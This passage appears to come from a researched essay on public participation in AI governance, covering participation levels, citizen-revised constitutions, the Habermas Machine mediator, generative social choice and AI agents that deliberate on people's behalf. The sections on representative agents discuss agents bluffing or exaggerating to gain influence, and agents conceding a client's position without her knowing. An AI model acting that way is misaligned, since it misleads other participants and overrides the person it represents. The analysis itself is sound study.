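| 3 | Produces a binding decision | None of these cases |
| 4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions and binds | Meta's Oversight Board, for rulings on individual posts |
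| 5 | Also decides when and how public processes take place | None of these cases |

Ovadya and colleagues assign levels to the Anthropic experiment and the two Meta bodies. By their definitions, the OpenAI survey belongs at level 1, because the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. The chain-of-alignment study was research, and its results were not binding on anyone. But because its second group of participants voted on finished objectives, a company could raise the process to level 2 or 3 by promising in advance to use whichever objectives passed.

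A higher level isn't always more democratic. Meta can't overrule the Oversight Board's decisions about individual posts, but the board was not designed to represent the public, while the Community Forums are designed to be representative but only advise Meta. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are informed and really deliberate, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can hold the organisation to its promises. They warn that giving more power to a poor process can commit an organisation to a bad decision.

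Several of the framework's authors work for Meta or for organisations that run public consultations, so they have an interest in seeing more consultations. Even so, the framework makes it harder for a company to describe a survey as democratic governance. The research survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major AI companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. The single clause at Anthropic and the reworded passages at OpenAI are small exceptions.

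### Proposals for a standing process

All these experiments asked people once. Beltoft and colleagues want a constitution that citizens can keep revising, and use a Danish national AI model as their example. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide. Each provision would carry one of three labels. A provision is settled if nobody has a serious objection after deliberation. It is contested if a group still has a moral disagreement that better information wouldn't resolve, in which case the constitution prints the minority's version beside the main one. It is underdetermined if the committee chooses to leave the matter open, for example because countries' laws conflict.

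Under this scheme, the public's constitution could have recorded the two failed statements about the common good and individual liberty as a disagreement. That would have been more informative than leaving both out, and recording disagreements would also help outsiders notice if the same group lost every time. But a chatbot still has to respond when a user raises a contested matter. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that it could describe the range of views, follow the majority's version by default or pass the question to a human, and they leave this choice to whoever trains and deploys the model.

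They also simulated what would happen if some citizens took part in bad faith. In the simulation, 1,000 citizens proposed provisions, and a committee of 25 developers and 25 randomly chosen citizens voted on them. When the bad actors proposed harmful provisions, the process reliably kept at least 90% of the constitution harmless with up to 55% of citizens acting in bad faith. When they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the process met the same standard with up to 80% acting in bad faith.

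Much of this robustness follows from the assumption that the simulated developers are always honest. Even if 55% of citizens are malicious, only about 14 of the 50 committee members are. When developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer and at least three quarters of citizens were malicious, the typical constitution consisted almost entirely of harmful provisions. With three quarters of the seats, developers could outvote all the citizens, whether malicious or honest. The simulation also assumes that bad actors don't coordinate, and it doesn't test what happens when a company uses the committee to approve what it already wanted.

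Two other proposals would rely on power outside the companies. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier would tie a citizens' council on AI to federal procurement, which would give companies that want to sell to the US government a commercial reason to follow the council's rules. But a company with few government customers could ignore them, and a government hostile to the council could change its purchasing terms. The political theorist Hélène Landemore favours a global assembly of citizens. This would suit products used worldwide and include many people whom an American council leaves out, but no world government exists to enforce the assembly's decisions.

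### The case against asking the public

Public processes take time and money. The chain-of-alignment study needed about 600 members of the public and seven experts to cover three kinds of conversation about one subject, and people ask chatbots about thousands of subjects. In the simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, the committee could review only 20 items per round, and about 23% of harmless proposals were left out of the constitution even when everyone was honest. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic procedures needn't be slow if people invest in better ones. They would also reserve these procedures for decisions that greatly affect others and that those people can't easily avoid. That would rule out consulting the public about a chatbot's tone, but not about when a company may release a more powerful model. So far, companies have consulted the public mainly about how models should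 reply. Bachmann and colleagues distinguish such consultation from collective control, which includes a say in who takes part, at which stages, and with what influence on the outcome.

The public may also be wrong. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have often supported discrimination, and argues that a fair procedure doesn't guarantee good rules. It proposes holding AI systems to a minimum moral standard whatever people prefer. The paper makes the same complaint about existing practice, since a model trained on "human preferences" reflects whichever people the developer could afford to reach. But someone would have to write the minimum standard, and the public could reasonably ask to be involved in that too.

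Group-aware consensus, which was meant to protect minorities, protects only those that the software detects. If wheelchair users voted like everyone else on all but two or three statements, Polis would not put them in their own group, and their objections to those statements would barely affect the scores. People outside the sample have no protection. The public's constitution came from American adults, and OpenAI's survey left out anyone who couldn't read English, although both companies have users all over the world.

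Finally, someone may try to take over the process. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* warns of Sybil attacks, in which one person takes part under many false identities. These attacks are harder when a survey company recruits the participants, as in the Anthropic experiment, than when people join through an open website. Identity checks make them harder still, but may put off people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as the woman who supports the bus stop beside the hostel. The checks also don't limit the influence of the organiser, who chooses the examples, removes statements and sets the cut-off.

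## Can AI mediators and representatives carry private preferences into a public decision?

The woman who supports the bus stop beside the hostel wants her neighbours to hear her reasons without finding out that they are hers. A mediator could make this possible by asking each resident privately what they want, then publishing one proposal for the whole group. If all ten households on a street secretly want the stop but are waiting for others to speak up, a mediator could find this out in one round, because nobody has to go first.

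A human mediator has time for only a limited number of private conversations, while a language model can hold thousands at once. Some people may also find it easier to confide in a machine because they won't run into it in daily life. But leaving out names doesn't always keep what they say confidential. In a group of five, a published statement that mentions a participant's brother in prison would identify that participant.

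### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a mediator of this kind that they built at Google DeepMind and named after Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups, usually of five, and takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
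3. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the leading drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements, and the members rank those.
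7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

This reward model keeps each member's preferences separate until the vote, whereas the one in ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons into one set of scores. The vote uses the Schulze method, which elects any draft that beats every other draft head to head and uses the sizes of the majorities to settle cycles. Adding near-copies of a draft doesn't split its vote, which matters because a language model tends to produce many similar drafts.

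The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK and covered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The mediators were amateurs and could not revise their work after criticism, so a skilled professional might have done better, though they would have needed more than a few seconds.

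The critiques helped. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had worked on it, so another experiment gave the machine the critiques in some cases and not in others. Groups preferred the revisions that used the critiques.

### Did people change their minds?

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average after mediation, and in the first of three large samples the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not become less divided.

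Opinions also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement had won, so the convergence may come from private mediation and a joint statement, whether a person or an AI writes it. Participants themselves reported moving closer to the group in only 30% of rounds and reported no change in 60%.

The researchers also estimated how much the statements reflected each side's position by converting the texts into numerical representations of their meaning. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, presumably because they had more to criticise. Opinions still moved towards the majority on balance, with the majority side growing in about 30% of rounds and the minority side in 20% to 26%.

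In April and May 2023, 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population used the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly that met for three one-hour sessions and covered nine questions. Participants' views tended to move in the same direction on five of them. Support for making asylum easier to obtain, for example, rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts. But the assembly heard no expert witnesses. Every group also used the machine, so nobody knows how far opinions would have moved without it.

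Tessler and colleagues expect private mediation to protect people from social pressure. Their experiments measured how much people liked the statements and how their opinions changed. These measurements don't show whether anyone told the machine something they would have hidden from the group. The participants were strangers online, so they had less reason to hide their views from each other than neighbours do.

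### What a private mediator can get wrong or leave out

Tessler and others discuss the system's fairness in a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). The drafts may omit a compromise that some members would have liked. The reward model may wrongly predict the rankings of people who write in non-standard English, which the essay compares to giving some voters a confusing ballot. The essay suggests showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. The voting rule also reflects one view of fairness, and an organiser could replace it with a rule that favours minorities.

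Nobody has shown that the method works for a thousand people, and a statement that all of them endorse might contain very little. It would also be hard to check whether such a statement reflected people's real opinions. The essay proposes seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But a view held by one resident in ten would have about one supporter at each table, so it could be dropped in any of the three rounds of compromise.

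Participants never speak to one another, so they have little chance to build trust or sympathy. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support this human side of deliberation. The machine also supplies no facts. Ovadya and colleagues point out that it looks for common ground among people who are already informed, so an organiser would need another way to inform participants.

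*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection from a critic named Volpe, that Habermas never wanted anyone to steer a discussion towards consensus. A system that looks for words everyone will endorse may find them before anyone has been persuaded. Tessler and others reply in their essay that common ground can be modest. A statement that the street agrees it needs a night bus but disagrees about the hostel would count as common ground, and would show the city what to put to a vote.

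Some people will also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics don't take part, any common ground will be among people who trust AI.

### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that produces a short list of statements representing people's views in proportion to how many people hold them. The method doesn't seek consensus, so the statements may contradict each other. It uses two kinds of language model query. In a discriminative query, the model estimates how well a given statement would represent a given person. In a generative query, it writes a new statement meant to satisfy a certain number of people as well as possible.

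Suppose five statements must represent 100 residents, so each should represent 20 people. The method searches for the statement whose twentieth-highest rating is as high as possible and assigns it to the 20 residents who rate it highest. It then repeats this with the remaining 80, and so on. Maximizing the lowest rating among all 100 residents would instead produce something bland that nobody minds, while maximizing only the highest rating could produce a statement that perfectly suits one person.

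This procedure guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Suppose 20 residents work nights and would all rate some possible statement at least 4 out of 5. At least one of them must then get a statement that they rate at least 4. In the first round that assigns a statement to any of the 20, all of them are still available, so the method could choose the statement they all like. The statement it does choose must therefore have a twentieth-highest rating of at least 4, so everyone assigned in that round rates their statement 4 or more.

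A guarantee for one person in 20 becomes stronger as a group grows. A group of 15 has no guarantee, but if 40 residents share the view, no 20 of them can all score below 4, so at least 21 must score 4 or higher.

The proof assumes that the language model answers every query perfectly. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the answers get worse. They also limit the total length of the list instead of the number of statements. For example, with 200 residents and 100 words, a 20-word statement needs 40 supporters. If 90% of people hold one view and 10% hold the opposite, the first view gets 90% of the words, so a reader won't mistake a small minority for half the public.

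Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They asked 100 US residents for their opinions, produced five statements, and showed them to 100 other residents. In the second group, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one felt less than well represented. However, Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants liked statements about as much when they came from a language model with simple instructions. The more elaborate method's advantage is its proof of proportionality, which participants can't see by reading a statement.

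For the woman who supports the hostel stop, a list is clearly better than a consensus in one way, because if enough residents secretly agree with her, their view appears without being softened for the other side. But a list of five conflicting statements doesn't settle where the bus should stop.

### Agents that argue for people

*Habermolt* (2026) observes that however fast the mediator is, participants must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so their attention limits how much they can take part in. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate in their place.

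Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this idea with simulated and real people. In their system, an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it after each round.

They first ran 1,000 discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents, using simulated people. Every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity because the agents already agreed. To create conflict, the researchers then asked the agents to divide a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and paying people for their data.

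The main experiment consisted of 5,947 simulated discussions, each among five agents. The researchers randomly varied the instructions each agent received and measured how close the final budget came to what its simulated person wanted. If someone wants to split the money 60, 20, 10 and 10 and the group chooses 40, 30, 20 and 10, then 20% of the money is allocated differently from what they wanted and the similarity is 80 points.

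Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated percentages or spoke later in the round. Arguing more analytically made no difference. The underlying model mattered too. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. A second experiment of 6,000 discussions used only Google's Gemini models and found these effects:

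| Change in the agent's behaviour | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 |
| One point less cooperative on a ten-point scale | 0.34 |
| Stating the person's true percentages instead of none | 2.45 |
| Demanding exaggerated percentages instead of none | 2.12 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.75 |

These gains look small, but the benefit of having an agent at all was also small. In the second experiment, the match between a person's wishes and their own group's budget averaged 75.0 points, compared with 68.8 for the budgets of groups they had no part in. Writing 100 words per message instead of 5 would add about 3.4 points, more than half of that 6.2-point difference.

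### The incentive to misreport returns

An easygoing resident now has a reason to tell her agent to be stubborn and long-winded. The Policy Writer can't see how much she cares and has to judge from what her agent says, much as RLHF treats a labeller's consistency as a sign of strong feeling. If everyone does this, nobody gains an advantage and the discussion gets worse. If only some people know to do it, they gain at the expense of the rest. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that some people do have more detailed or firmer views, which might justify a more forceful agent, but the system can't tell them from people who are pretending.

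The evidence on exaggerated numbers is more reassuring. Agents told to exaggerate would, for instance, demand 100% for a priority if their person wanted 60% and the draft gave it 40%. This worked better than giving no numbers, but in the main experiment honest numbers worked better still. In the Gemini experiment, the difference between exaggerated and honest numbers was not significant. These results don't prove that honesty works better, because the exaggerating agents had to wait for the first draft before asking for more, while the honest ones could state their numbers immediately. The experiments also tested only one rather crude way of exaggerating.

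If a cleverer bluff did help a client, she would have no reason to lie to an agent that bluffed skilfully for her, just as the residents had no reason to lie to a computer that exaggerated for them. The agent would mislead everyone else. If the organisers required agents to be honest, the client would have to deceive her own agent to get the same advantage.

Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak. A limit on words would also help, but neither limit would stop people from asking for a stubborn agent. The city could instead have the agents report their clients' preferences to a strategyproof rule. That would remove the reason to misreport to the rule, but the agents' discussion would no longer decide the result.

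### People who tried having a representative

Anthis and colleagues also ran a preregistered study (they published their hypotheses in advance) with 746 people in the United States. Each person tried three processes in random order. In one they joined the discussion themselves, and in another an agent spoke for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction out of ten was 7.6 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

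Most people therefore preferred to speak for themselves, although this meant talking with four AI agents and no other humans. Opinions split evenly when participants were asked to compare an agent with a discussion among people, which they had not tried. The paper reports that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, based on a separate questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, agents closed only a little over half of the gap. Participants did not rate the agents' process as significantly less fair than taking part themselves.

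Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately. One complained that the agent "was steamrolled", and people whose agents were less cooperative were more inclined to favour having an agent. But differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for taking part in person. Predicting people's preferences better may therefore not give them what they miss when an agent takes their place. Participants also revised their own budgets more after speaking for themselves (by 15.4 points on average) than after sending an agent (13.9).

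### Can a prediction count as consent?

A man who correctly predicts that his neighbour would lend him her ladder still ought to ask, because only her answer gives him permission. Likewise, a city that predicts a resident would accept a new timetable ought to ask her. Even a perfect prediction gives her no chance to refuse, or to accept on a condition that nobody had thought of.

Real predictions also contain errors. In an experiment on workplace policy, a language model that had read long interviews predicted people's positions with 82% accuracy. If its errors are independent, it predicts all the positions in a group of five correctly only about 37% of the time. The errors may also fall mostly on people with unusual combinations of views, whose positions a vote would have counted correctly.

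The systems differ in how much they rely on prediction. The Habermas Machine uses prediction to choose which drafts members see, and the members then vote. Anthis and colleagues told their agents never to accept or reject a proposal on a person's behalf, but an agent could change the position it argued for if the discussion undermined its client's reasons. The client might then find that her agent had given up her view because of an argument she had never heard. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* uses data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 election to explore personalised "digital twins" that would assist voters or act as their intermediaries.

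A defender of such twins can answer that people often let others decide for them, as when shareholders appoint proxies or close friends borrow a ladder without asking. A resident could authorise an agent to handle minor timetable changes. She would then have consented to the arrangement, though not to each decision. For that consent to mean much, she would need to know what the agent may decide, see what it said in her name, and be able to overrule it before a decision takes effect. Checking everything would use up the time the agent was meant to save, so this works best for decisions that matter little or are easy to reverse.

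### Do the losers accept the result?

Losers' consent is political scientists' term for people accepting a decision that went against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), by the team that ran the workplace experiment, tested whether AI could encourage it. The 181 participants voted on three proposals, including a US minimum wage of $30 an hour, and each then saw all three decisions go against them. Some had first given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI. Some saw a display that placed other participants along a line from opposition to support, and could click on a participant to hear recordings of that person's experiences.

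The display raised trust in the decisions by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had reached them by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, which was not quite statistically significant. People did not change their views on the policies, so the display seems to have helped them accept decisions they disagreed with.

The interview made people feel more heard but did not significantly raise their trust. The display also raised trust much less among people who had given an interview (an effect of about 0.18) than among those who had not (0.71). Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing. A city that listens to everyone in private and then announces a decision may therefore disappoint the people it listened to most carefully.

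Hearing other people's voices and life stories helped those on the losing side. The woman who supports the hostel stop can't share hers, even under a false name, without risking that a neighbour will recognise it. A mediator could publish a summary of her experience instead, but participants said the voices made others seem like real people. The city may have to choose between protecting her privacy and persuading those who lose.

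The experiment used paid volunteers and imaginary decisions, so it provides little evidence about people who actually lose a bus service. It also shows that people can come to trust a process that doesn't deserve their trust. To make the outcomes look plausible, the researchers chose which profiles each participant saw so that average support matched a result fixed in advance. Some participants suspected that the percentages were not real, but hearing their own recordings convinced them, correctly, that the profiles were genuine.

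### Who controls the mediator

An operator who wanted a particular result could use the same display. They could also choose the question, the instructions for drafting statements, the data that train the reward model and the rule that combines the rankings. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the researcher Palomo Hernández's point that such choices encode a view of what deliberation is for. A company that used its own model to mediate a consultation about that model's rules would have a conflict of interest.

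The operator also learns what people said in confidence. The hostel supporter's neighbours may never see her opinion, but it is stored on a server with whatever identifies her account. Randomised response avoids this problem, but a mediator that needs her reasons can't easily use it.

Revel and Pénigaud want designers to disclose their choices so that people can judge and, where appropriate, consent to them. The city could publish the drafting instructions and the voting rule before anyone takes part, and let an independent body check the statements against the private opinions. It could also give the same opinions to a second mediator from another developer. If the two mediators produced very different statements, residents would know that the choice of mediator had affected the result. If the statements agreed, the mediators might still share a bias, so residents would need to vote themselves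 before the city acted on either statement.
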